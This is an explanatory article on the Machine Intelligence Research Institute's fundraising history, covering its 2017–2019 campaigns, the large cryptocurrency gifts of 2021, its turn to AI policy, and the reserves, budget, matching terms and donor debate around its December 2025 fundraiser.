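# MIRI's return to public fundraising: the appeal planned for 2024 and held in December 2025

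## Why MIRI stopped holding fundraisers after 2019

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that warns of human extinction from artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment research, technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Since 2023 it has put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public that nobody should build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. MIRI (2025) says its communications team alerts the world to the danger and its governance team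 helps policymakers work out a response.

MIRI relies on grants and donations. In the late 2010s it ran a fundraiser at the end of each year, a public campaign with start and end dates and a dollar target. After the December 2019 fundraiser, it didn't hold another until December 2025, though people could still give through its website, and some did.

### The campaigns of 2017, 2018 and 2019

MIRI's fundraisers peaked in December 2017. According to *Fundraising Success* (2018), 358 donors gave $2,504,625, twice the highest of MIRI's three targets. Two thirds of the money came as cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and Ethereum. The largest gift, $763,970, came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Christian Calderon gave $367,575, three professional poker players gave $300,000 in matching funds, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity,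 gave $100,000. Those four sums made up 61% of the total.

A year later, the number of donors was almost the same, but the total was less than half as large. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* counts $951,817 from 348 donors, though MIRI later put the total at $947,000. The fall in cryptocurrency donations accounts for the whole difference between the two years. Cryptocurrency brought in about $1.65M in 2017, but its holders gave only about 6% of the 2018 total, or some $57,000. Matching schemes, in which a sponsor adds to what others donate, supplied about 37% of the 2018 total. MIRI passed its main target of $500,000 but not its higher one of $1.2M.

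MIRI (2019) sought $1M in its 2019 fundraiser. It had doubled its research team in two years, to nearly 20 people, and hoped to add about ten more by the end of 2021. It expected to spend $6.8M in 2020, up from around $6M. To hire with confidence, it wanted reserves equal to 1.25–1.5 years of spending, a goal it has since increased to two years. The campaign raised $601,120 from at least 259 donors (MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one).

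MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall, without estimating how much each one mattered. Cryptocurrency prices were well below their 2017 level, and some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for prices to rise. MIRI also kept its research private by default. Some donors objected to that policy, and others felt they could not compare MIRI with other places to give without more published work. Another possible reason was chance. One to four large donors tended to determine a campaign's outcome, many of them gave only once or occasionally, and nobody gave more than $100,000 in 2019.

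The other reasons concerned donors' circumstances and MIRI's past advice. A 2018 change in US tax law had led some supporters to alter the size and timing of their gifts. MIRI took part in one matching scheme, down from three the year before. Some donors may have thought that MIRI, at its new size, had less use for each extra dollar. Some who had been earning money to give away had gone to work directly on the causes they cared about. MIRI had also tended to tell people that a gift now was worth more than a gift later, which may have led some donors to give in 2017 and 2018 instead of waiting.

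The cryptocurrency explanation fits the fall in fundraising from 2017 to 2018 very well, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) confirms that donors with ties to cryptocurrency have given substantially in boom years. It explains little of the further drop of about $346,000 in 2019, because those donors had already all but disappeared from the 2018 campaign. A decline in matching is a more likely explanation for that drop, since poker players matched $229,000 of gifts to MIRI in 2018 and Facebook's one-day scheme matched $45,915 in 2019. MIRI depended on large donors in all three years. Without its four largest sums, the record 2017 campaign would have raised about $973,000, close to the 2018 total.

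The shortfall was minor for MIRI's finances. The missing $399,000 would have paid for about three weeks of the 2020 budget, and MIRI entered that year with 1.2–1.4 years of reserves, nearly as much as it had wanted. The December campaign amounted to about 13% of MIRI's 2019 contributions, which totaled $4,548,281 according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings.

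Large grants brought in far more money. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes a planned $3.75M grant to MIRI over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists another $2,652,500 over two years from 2019. By April 2026, 4,872 contributors had given to MIRI since its founding. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9M and Buterin with $5.4M.

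### The gifts of 2020 and 2021

Within four months of the 2019 campaign, MIRI had far more than the missing sum. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant up to then, $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy over two years. With about $1.06M still to come from the 2019 grant, MIRI would receive $4.38M a year for 2020 and 2021, roughly 60% of what it expected to spend. The new grant was for general support, so MIRI could decide how to use it. Open Philanthropy based the amount on the combined judgments of a committee. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, was originally going to provide $1.46M of it, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders covered his part. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the other $6,243,750 with an award date of February 2020.

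MIRI held no fundraiser in December 2020. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) gives two reasons. The first was the support MIRI had already received that year: $4.38M from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (a grantmaker funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn), and about $1.1M from others. The second was that MIRI's research was in transition, so it would "wait to make our case to donors when our plans are more solid". The pause therefore began partly because MIRI did not know what it would be asking donors to fund, which would have made a campaign awkward even if MIRI had been short of money.

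Two gifts the following spring removed any financial pressure for years. In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who had given MIRI $1.01M in 2017, donated 3,001 MKR. The tokens carry voting rights in MakerDAO, a project that runs a cryptocurrency with a stable value. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reports that MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, so the gift's value no longer depended on their market price. Buterin gave 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159, at about the same time. Together, the gifts came to just under $20M, 33 times what the 2019 campaign raised.

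The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5M of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, $10M in all, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The table shows that schedule alongside MIRI's donor-restricted net assets, which are assets that donors had reserved for a particular purpose or time. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a profile built from tax filings. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025), and the last figure comes from its *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

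| Year | Most that MIRI could spend from the gift | Rest of the gift at year-end, if MIRI spent the maximum | All donor-restricted net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | $13,092,829 | $13,968,747 |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $10,592,829 | $11,580,012 |
| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $8,092,829 | $9,007,567 |
| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $5,592,829 | $6,251,692 |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | $0 | $195,310 |

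The last two columns never differ by as much as $1M. Smaller restricted gifts probably explain the difference, and MIRI seems to have drawn all or nearly all of the full amount each year. In practice the donation worked like a grant paid in annual installments. $2.5M was 37% of MIRI's expenses in 2021, 47% in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2024. The condition also kept MIRI from spending the money early, in years when it had no settled plan. The last installment, in 2025, was the largest, and at the end of that year MIRI asked the public for money again.

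### Lower spending

MIRI (2024) attributed the pause both to the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and to its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. In 2025, MIRI attributed the pause to that support alone.

The cutback stemmed from a research program that MIRI had started in 2017 and kept largely private. Nate Soares, then its executive director, had hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could align and that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train today's neural networks. In the 2019 appeal he still reported a sense of steady progress, though slower than he had expected. A year later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried the work out badly,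 the problem was simply too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. He also thought the field had to succeed before AI with general abilities arrived, and that it was better to abandon a program this slow for one with a real chance of meeting that deadline.

Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue the work and others looked for something new. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that there had been less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was looking for other approaches. In 2022 MIRI set up a new machine-learning team to pursue a research agenda that Soares sponsored. But this was a smaller operation than the one MIRI had described to donors in 2019, when it planned to keep hiring and expected its costs to rise as it did.

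The tax filings for these years, again from ProPublica, show the size of both causes. Net assets, which are what MIRI owned minus what it owed, are not quite the same as the reserves MIRI quotes in its posts, but the two rise and fall together.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 |
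| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 |

MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, when its team was largest and it was also paying to relocate staff during the pandemic. Spending reached its low in 2022. If MIRI had kept spending at the 2020 rate, it would have spent about $4.1M more from 2021 to 2023 than it did. That saving is substantial for an organization of this size, but it is about a fifth of what the two cryptocurrency gifts brought in. The comparison somewhat understates the saving, since the 2019 plans pointed to a budget that kept growing, but the gifts still contributed more to MIRI's finances than the lower spending did.

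This greatly extended MIRI's runway. At the end of 2021, its net assets of $29.6M would have covered nearly four years of spending at the 2020 rate, or more than five and a half years at the 2022 rate. Not all of that was available immediately, because donors had placed restrictions on almost $14M.

Most of the 2021 peak came from exceptional gifts. On its tax return for 2024, *Form 990* (2025), MIRI had to list five years of contributions excluding "unusual grants", a category for large, atypical gifts. The 2021 figure is $5,307,865, so MIRI had excluded about $20.5M, slightly more than the anonymous gift and Buterin's combined. Ordinary giving also fell after the two-year Open Philanthropy grant ended, to $1.6M in 2022 and $1.2M in 2023. In 2022 and 2023 combined, MIRI received $2.8M in contributions and spent $12.2M.

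MIRI's net assets fell by $5.9M in 2022, although its expenses exceeded its revenue by only $3.4M. Its audited accounts included a further loss of about $2.4M, almost certainly on investments, which the tax return does not subtract from revenue. By the end of 2023, MIRI had spent or lost a third of its peak net assets but still held more than twice as much as when it last ran a fundraiser.

### The turn to policy and communications

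MIRI found its new plan in 2023 and announced it in January 2024. The plan made policy and public communication the top priorities and put research third. Malo Bourgon, until then the chief operating officer, became chief executive around the same time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first issue since July 2022, summarizes the reasoning. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

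Events of the previous year led to both changes of mind. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected, and those people came to think it more likely that dangerous AI needed few or no further breakthroughs. People outside the field also showed more interest than MIRI had foreseen at the start of that year. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky that called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

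Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. Where governments lacked the political will for a ban, MIRI would press them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Its communications work was meant to support these aims by making it normal for officials and the public to discuss extinction.

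One staff member dissented on record, arguing that over the medium and long term, research was what MIRI could do better than others, and that technical arguments to government advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments to the public. MIRI went ahead, and during 2024 it hired and trained people for the new teams. In December 2020 it had postponed making its case to donors until it had a settled plan. It now had one, and intended to present it in a fundraiser at the end of 2024.

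## The December 2024 update that replaced a fundraiser

MIRI planned to end 2024 with its first fundraiser since 2019, but did not hold one. It found that it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it ran past fundraisers. On 2 December 2024 it instead published a short status update (MIRI, 2024), which Alex Vermeer, the deputy chief executive, wrote with help from four colleagues. They told supporters that MIRI did not urgently need money, and that they did not know how easily it could raise more because its strategy was now so different from the one its donors had funded.

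### Reserves of $16M

MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16M in reserves. It projected spending $5.6M in 2024 and $6.5M–$7M in 2025, but said the 2025 figure depended heavily on how many people it hired. It aimed to hold at least two years of reserves. A year later, MIRI explained that reserves of that size let it hire staff, start projects with long time horizons and balance fundraising against its other work.

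MIRI's $16M would last 2.3 years at $7M a year, or 2.5 years at $6.5M. MIRI's estimate of "just over two years" is lower, probably because it expected spending to keep growing. It would have $9M–$9.5M left after paying for 2025, so a 2026 budget of up to about $9M would be consistent with its estimate. MIRI did not publish a forecast for 2026.

At its 2025 spending rate, MIRI needed $13M–$14M for two years of reserves, and it had $2M–$3M more than that. Its 2019 goal of 1.25–1.5 years would have required only $8.1M–$10.5M, so raising the goal meant that MIRI would need its next fundraiser sooner.

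Earlier in 2024 MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending by December. It said they had not because it spent less than expected and kept most of its reserves in US and foreign stocks and bonds, which did well that year. According to MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024, the investments returned $1,424,266 after fees. That would cover about two and a half months of spending at the 2025 rate, and it was more than twice what donors gave MIRI in 2024. The 2023 return was slightly larger, at $1,538,483.

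### What MIRI asked supporters for

The update had no target or deadline. MIRI asked for donations and for "expressions of donor interest", and said both would be especially useful over the next few months. It wanted to hire a few more communications specialists and governance researchers in 2025, but it did not know how many of the people who funded its alignment research in 2019 would pay for policy and communications. It planned to treat the response as an early sign of whether it could afford larger teams in the years ahead.

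MIRI thought the new work might well be easier to fund than the old. Scientists and the public had paid more attention to the risk of extinction from AI over the previous two years. The case for the new strategy was also simpler and less technical. In MIRI's summary, building superintelligence before people are ready is likely to cause a catastrophe, and they are nowhere near ready, so they should not build it. MIRI added that few scientists were saying this candidly to policymakers or the public, and that it was well placed to do so.

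In the update, MIRI said less about why the work might be harder to fund, mentioning only that past donors might not share its new priorities and that much had changed in the world in five years. It said that if money proved hard to find, it would have to change its plans drastically and scale back its ambitions.

The update was a weak test of donors' interest. A large response would have been informative, since people would have given without a deadline, a matching grant or an urgent need, but a small one could have meant either that donors disliked the new strategy or that they saw no reason to give to an organization with two years of money.

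MIRI's accounts limit how much the update could have raised by the end of 2024. MIRI received $595,906 in grants and contributions that year, half the 2023 figure and the lowest of any year since 2019. Donors reserved $310,000 of that for particular purposes, almost certainly AI Impacts, a research project that MIRI houses. The remaining $285,906 equaled 4% of MIRI's expenses, and some of it must have arrived before December. MIRI made little effort to raise money that year, though, spending $22,430 on fundraising, down from $158,442 in 2023.

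### The update and the audited accounts

Supporters could not check the $16M when MIRI published it. The auditors had signed the 2023 accounts in October 2024, but did not sign the 2024 accounts until June 2025. MIRI did not define "reserves", and several figures in the 2024 accounts could correspond to it. The table divides each of them by the spending MIRI forecast for 2025 and by the $7,655,642 it actually spent that year.

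| Measure at the end of 2024 | Amount | Years at $7M | Years at $6.5M | Years at actual 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves projected in the update | $16,000,000 | 2.29 | 2.46 | 2.09 |
| Net assets | $15,242,215 | 2.18 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| All financial assets | $14,971,344 | 2.14 | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Cash and investments | $14,776,902 | 2.11 | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| Financial assets minus donor-restricted net assets | $8,719,652 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.14 |

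Net assets include office equipment and other things that MIRI could not readily spend. Financial assets, which are closest to what people usually mean by reserves, consist of cash, investments, cryptocurrency and money that donors have promised but not yet paid. MIRI's came to about $1M less than it had projected.

Most of that gap seems to come from higher spending. MIRI began 2024 with $19.8M in financial assets, according to its *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024). Adding its 2024 income of $2.07M and subtracting the projected $5.6M of spending gives $16.3M, close to the figure in the update. But MIRI's expenses were $6,481,120, about $880,000 more than projected. It also spent $340,156 on equipment and fitting out an office, which accountants record as assets rather than expenses.

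An error of $880,000 is large for a projection published with one month of the year left, since MIRI spent about $540,000 in an average month. The projection may have left out AI Impacts, which has its own donors, but whose staff work at MIRI and whose money passes through MIRI's accounts. Changes in the restricted balances imply that MIRI spent about $561,000 on the project in 2024, which would explain nearly two thirds of the error. But the range of past expenses in the same update, $5.4M to $7.7M, matches totals that include AI Impacts. For this explanation to be true, MIRI would have had to count its costs in two different ways.

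The last row of the table makes MIRI look much poorer than it was, because the liquidity note in the accounts subtracts all $6,251,692 of donor-restricted net assets as unavailable for general spending within a year. According to another note, $166,395 of this was for AI Impacts and $6,085,297 was under time restrictions. Most of the time-restricted money was the last installment of the anonymous 2021 gift, which MIRI could spend from the start of 2025. By the end of that year, no time-restricted money remained. So only the AI Impacts money was unavailable for MIRI's own work, and it was too small to change the runway.

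Based on its forecast spending, MIRI met its two-year goal, though with less to spare than it had told supporters. In 2025 it spent 9% more than the top of its forecast, and at that rate its financial assets at the end of 2024 would have lasted slightly less than two years.

### Spending on communications and governance

MIRI did not give supporters a separate budget for the work it was asking them to consider funding. Its accounts divide spending by function, so they give a rough idea of how far the new strategy had progressed.

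| Function | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $3,579,503 | $5,098,504 | $3,249,353 |
| Outreach | $193,521 | $948,460 | $1,758,514 |
| Management and general | $1,454,192 | $871,300 | $1,450,823 |
| Fundraising | $134,589 | $158,442 | $22,430 |
| Total | $5,361,805 | $7,076,706 | $6,481,120 |

The 2023 total is higher than the one in MIRI's tax return, mainly because the accounts include $224,584 of donated office space.

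Outreach grew from 4% of MIRI's spending in 2022 to 13% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. The 2023 figure includes a $200,000 grant to another organization. Excluding that grant, Outreach spending more than doubled in 2024. Most of the increase went to staff. Outreach salaries rose from $383,525 to $1,405,632, while Research salaries fell from $3,290,972 to $2,304,577. Total salaries rose by only 4%, so MIRI had largely shifted salary spending from Research to Outreach.

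Research spending fell by $1.85M. Lower spending on salaries accounted for just over half of the decrease, and a $450,351 fall in payments to contractors for about a quarter. About a tenth came from MIRI recording more of its rent under management.

These figures understate the change in strategy, because Research includes governance. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes only governance work in its account of the 2024 research program, and the three papers it lists are all about governance. One covers how countries could verify an international agreement on AI. The other two concern evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out whether a model is dangerous. They discuss what such tests can and cannot establish, and why regulators should require developers to state the assumptions behind them. MIRI still paid for some alignment research, but its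 accounts do not show how much. Governance spending presumably rose while MIRI was building its governance team, and if so, alignment spending must have fallen further than the Research total.

Very little of the money went to lobbying in the legal sense, meaning attempts to influence legislation. MIRI reported spending $56,933 on lobbying in 2024, only 12% of the $475,435 that a charity of its size could have spent without paying a tax penalty. Yet a member of its communications team wrote that December that MIRI's charitable status limited its work in Washington.

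### How readers responded

MIRI (2024) also posted the update on the forum LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who donate to reduce risks from AI. One Effective Altruism Forum reader found it unusual that an end-of-year review contained "barely any details" of what MIRI had done, and asked why donors should choose it over other organizations that work on AI risk. A LessWrong reader followed the update's links, found two governance papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky, and asked whether that was the full output for the year.

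A member of the communications team replied that it wasn't, but agreed that MIRI had published little. Much of the year had gone into hiring, setting up teams and moving to a larger office. The communications staff had worked mainly on long projects that they could not yet announce, and some work, such as meetings with policymakers, produced nothing to publish.

Later that month Roko, a forum user, asked what MIRI had done in the past 12 months. The most recent tax filing he could find showed about $20M in assets, and MIRI's website listed a workshop from 2018 and papers from 2015. The communications team had already acknowledged that the site was out of date.

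Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* gave a fuller account in April 2025, four months after MIRI had asked for expressions of interest. The team began 2024 with two people and hired three more by the end of that April. Its strategy separated "rock" content, such as books, websites and explainers meant to last, from "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that respond to the news. In 2024 the team put most of its effort into rock content, which takes longer to produce. It missed its launch dates for a new website, partly because of trouble with web developers and changes of strategy.

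Writing was the hardest problem. MIRI's senior staff knew many of the ways technically minded people misunderstand its arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to a wider public. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. Gretta Duleba, who managed the team, had concluded by the spring that these disagreements were a major obstacle to publishing anything. Howe (2025) adds in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, though they had expected to spend 2024 building capacity.

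This supports both the staff's explanation for the quiet year and the readers' complaint. MIRI wanted to know whether donors would support its new work but had little of that work to show them. Its update mentioned a forthcoming book in a single phrase, without a title or a date. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the staff member called the question about choosing MIRI over other organizations "totally fair". They added that MIRI would welcome donations now, but that it was reasonable for donors to wait for "a proper call for funds next year".

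## The December 2025 fundraiser and its budget

On 1 December 2025, MIRI opened the fundraiser it had put off the year before, with Alex Vermeer again as lead author of the appeal (MIRI 2025). It aimed to raise $6M by midnight on 31 December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had offered up to $1.6M to match other donors' gifts. As with the 2024 update, MIRI planned to use the response to decide how far to expand.

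### How MIRI set the target

MIRI set its target to bring its reserves up to two years of spending. Its budget projections for 2026 had a median of $8M, so two years of reserves came to $16M. It expected to end 2025 with $10M if it raised nothing more, $6M short of that goal. SFF's grant could supply $1.6M of the $6M, and donors would have to give the other $4.4M.

The $10M stretch target seems to come from the same calculation with a larger budget. At the upper end of its projections, MIRI would spend $10M or more in a year. The table shows the results for both budgets and for the $7.1M MIRI expected to spend in 2025.

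| Yearly spending | Two years of reserves | Shortfall with $10M in hand | Needed from donors after the full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.1M | $14.2M | $4.2M | $2.6M |
| $8M | $16M | $6M | $4.4M |
| $10M | $20M | $10M | $8.4M |

MIRI would therefore have been $4.2M short of its goal even without growing, and each extra $1M in the yearly budget added $2M to the target. The two-year goal contributed more to the shortfall than the planned growth did. Under its 2019 goal of 1.25–1.5 years, MIRI would have wanted reserves of $10M–$12M and would have been at most $2M short. MIRI was not about to run out of money, since $10M would pay for 15 months at the median budget.

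MIRI called the target ambitious. The $4.4M it needed from donors was about 75% more than its record 2017 campaign had raised, and over seven times what it had received in grants and contributions in 2024. MIRI warned that its projections were very uncertain. According to its audited accounts, it spent $7.66M in 2025, about $560,000 more than it had estimated a month before the year ended.

### The 2026 budget

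MIRI gave donors a breakdown of the median projection in a footnote, which it described as oversimplified.

| Heading | People | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M (programs) | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M (programs) | $2.3M |
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M (cost of doing business) | $2.6M |
| Sum | $5.4M | $2.6M | $8.1M |

The figures don't add up exactly because MIRI rounded them. Outreach accounts for 40% of the budget and Research for 28%, though MIRI called the split roughly even. Two thirds of the budget would go to people. Outreach spending would nearly double from the $1.76M in the 2024 accounts, though MIRI may have categorized its costs differently in those accounts.

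In the budget, Outreach covers communications and some governance work. Research covers alignment and the rest of the governance work, as it did in the 2024 accounts. Donors could therefore see roughly what MIRI planned to spend on communications, but not on governance.

The projection included $0.6M–$1M for new staff. MIRI assumed they would join at different times. Someone who started in July would add only half a year's pay to the 2026 budget but a full year's pay to the 2027 budget. If MIRI hired as planned, $16M would probably last somewhat less than two years.

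### What the money was for

The communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president. MIRI wanted someone to follow AI news and coordinate responses, someone to measure which arguments and formats worked, and someone to keep in touch with allies such as journalists and the safety teams at AI companies. It was unsure whether it would hire one or two people or many more, partly because it did not know how much it would raise.

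The team had focused on long-lasting "rock" content in 2024. In 2026 it expected to produce less new material, respond to the news more often, and help other people use its existing writing to warn their own audiences.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team (TGT) studies how an international halt to superintelligence could work. It had mostly asked broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that advanced AI requires. In 2025 it helped write *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI published alongside a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The team then developed the treaty draft into a draft international agreement.

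MIRI wanted to turn this work into proposals that legislators could use. If a government were willing to monitor AI chips, for example, TGT would set out which laws it could pass first and what each option would cost. TGT would also study how to verify chip use in ways that owners could not tamper with, and what legislation would require such checks. To do this, MIRI wanted researchers, people with policy experience and writers who could make technical material readable. It also wanted more spokespeople, because Bourgon, Soares and TGT's own researchers had done most of the talking to policymakers.

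### The record MIRI offered donors

MIRI had little new work to show a year earlier, but by December 2025 it could point to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Reviewers were often sharply divided, but interviews with the authors drew millions of views. Endorsements came from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, several former National Security Council directors, and public figures as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

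MIRI also listed governance work. TGT had published a research agenda and taken part in working groups on the European Union's AI code of practice. Just before the appeal, Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee, and TGT's Aaron Scher spoke to a United Nations scientific advisory board.

Most of this shows that the book got attention. MIRI said it wanted people to understand the danger and respond adequately, and that it was too early to judge with any confidence whether the book had achieved this. Its evidence of changed minds came from its own conversations. Members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, and meetings with policymakers felt more productive than a year before. These signs are encouraging, but people who disliked the book had little reason to tell MIRI, which did not yet have anyone whose job was to measure results.

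MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had earned, and that it did not expect any net income from sales. It did not say how much the book had cost, so donors could not compare the spending on MIRI's largest project with the attention the book received.

### How the match worked

SFF would match donations made before the deadline dollar for dollar, up to $1.6M. A $10,000 gift would bring MIRI $20,000 if all of it fell within that limit, but only $10,000 if donations had already reached $1.6M.

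MIRI had chosen these terms. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants choose a matching rate between 25 cents and $4 for each dollar they raise. At the highest rate, MIRI could have claimed $1.6M by raising $400,000, but SFF's process favors applicants who ask for less generous rates, because each SFF dollar then attracts more from other donors. MIRI also chose the earliest deadline, 31 December, though it could have had until the end of September 2026. An early deadline gives donors a reason to hurry, but it left MIRI only a month of campaigning to claim the money.

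MIRI would not have lost the whole grant by missing the limit, because SFF pays out whatever part an organization has matched, as long as that part is at least $10,000 in a quarter. Gifts from individuals, foundations and companies all count toward the match, except those from Tallinn or organizations he funds. Gifts count even if the donor hasn't heard of the match.

SFF's list of grants (2025) gives a slightly different figure for the match. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, made up of a $1,392,000 matching pledge and a $215,000 "speculation grant", which SFF can award before a round ends. SFF notes that some speculation grants in the round still depended on matching. MIRI's was probably one of them, since MIRI told donors that the full $1.6M depended on matching. If it was not, the limit was $1,392,000, and the next $208,000 or so in gifts went unmatched.

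SFF reached its figure by having "recommenders" estimate how useful more money would be to each applicant. Tallinn decides how far to trust each recommender and can adjust the results. Bourgon and Soares were both recommenders in 2025, an obvious potential conflict of interest. But 97% of the SFF money for MIRI came from a separate three-person panel that included neither of them, and their own panel recommended only $46,000.

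### What a dollar added

The matching offer appears to have been real, unlike some in which the sponsor would pay the full amount whatever donors gave. During the campaign, a part-time SFF worker wrote on LessWrong that any money MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn. SFF's total budget was flexible, so Tallinn would not necessarily have given that money to another charity.

The same worker guessed that SFF would have given MIRI less if it had not asked for matching, "but not a lot less". Asking for matching would help because SFF's algorithm estimates the value of a grant with and without the outside donations it should attract, and raises the applicant's priority accordingly. MIRI probably gained a somewhat larger offer and a better argument for donors, but it risked a sum that it could probably have received mostly as an ordinary grant.

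MIRI's earlier choice no longer mattered to a donor deciding whether to give. A small gift brought MIRI the amount given, plus an equal match if donations would otherwise have ended below the matching limit. A donor who thought this had an 80% chance could expect each dollar given to bring MIRI about $1.80. The chance looked high late in December, when MIRI had received only about $273,000 from donors.

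Donors eventually gave just over $1.8M, so MIRI would still have claimed the full match if any one small donor had given nothing. The margin was less than $200,000, because some donations arrived in 2026, too late for SFF to match. No small donor could have known this in advance, and MIRI claimed the match only because many of them gave.

Tallinn might have spent unclaimed matching funds on other groups, so the extra money for MIRI was not all extra money for reducing AI risk. The match was therefore worth most to donors who thought MIRI would use the money better than Tallinn otherwise would. The match also gave SFF information, as the SFF worker expected that if donors responded poorly, SFF would be less enthusiastic about MIRI in later rounds, though it was unclear by how much.

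To advise other donors, SFF (2025) simulated how its process would distribute more money. MIRI would have received $30,000 of an additional $5M, or $160,000 of an additional $15M. Each is about 1% of the total, compared with MIRI's share of nearly 5% of the funding SFF had already recommended. The simulation reflects the views of only twelve recommenders, weighted by Tallinn's trust in them, but it suggests that they saw better uses for most of the next few million dollars than MIRI's $6M target.

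### The dispute over evidence

When MIRI posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The reader believed that MIRI had kept most of its work private because publishing it might be dangerous. The reader wrote that this secrecy could be reasonable when asking large private donors for money but was a poor way to approach the public. Even for secret projects, the reader argued, MIRI could give the cost, the hours of work, the general type of project and any effects.

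Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the lists were missing because MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. He said secrecy was not the reason. In his view, this approach suited donors willing to pay for varied experiments, most of which might fail, and donors who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give MIRI less. He copied the exchange to LessWrong and explained that earlier drafts of the appeal had addressed the issue.

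Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who sat on the SFF panel that recommended most of MIRI's grant, gave donors similar advice in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He thought MIRI had accomplished a lot and strongly believed that people should fund it, but he advised giving only if MIRI's work fitted the donor's own view of the problem.

The reader was not satisfied, because other charities that change direction or run unusual projects still have to explain their results to donors who care about effectiveness. The reader asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI knew, which failures had been reasonable bets, how MIRI had divided its budget among the projects, and what they showed about the team's ability to carry out new ones.

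Sabien answered with his personal opinions. He counted the book as a clear success, along with MIRI's work on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. He considered a research push in 2020 and 2021 the right bet, but a failure that produced essentially nothing. He wrote that projects needed an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, and that smaller, clearer projects succeeded more often. He also thought that staff's estimates of a project's chance of success were usually about right.

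Sabien's answer was candid but covered only part of the request. He named outcomes but not their costs, even though the failed push took place in two years when MIRI spent $14.5M in total. As evidence that agent foundations had succeeded, he said other researchers had taken up many of its ideas. That is a reasonable test, but he gave none for the book. The claim about staff predictions would have been the most useful to donors, because it bears directly on MIRI's judgment, but he offered no predictions they could check.

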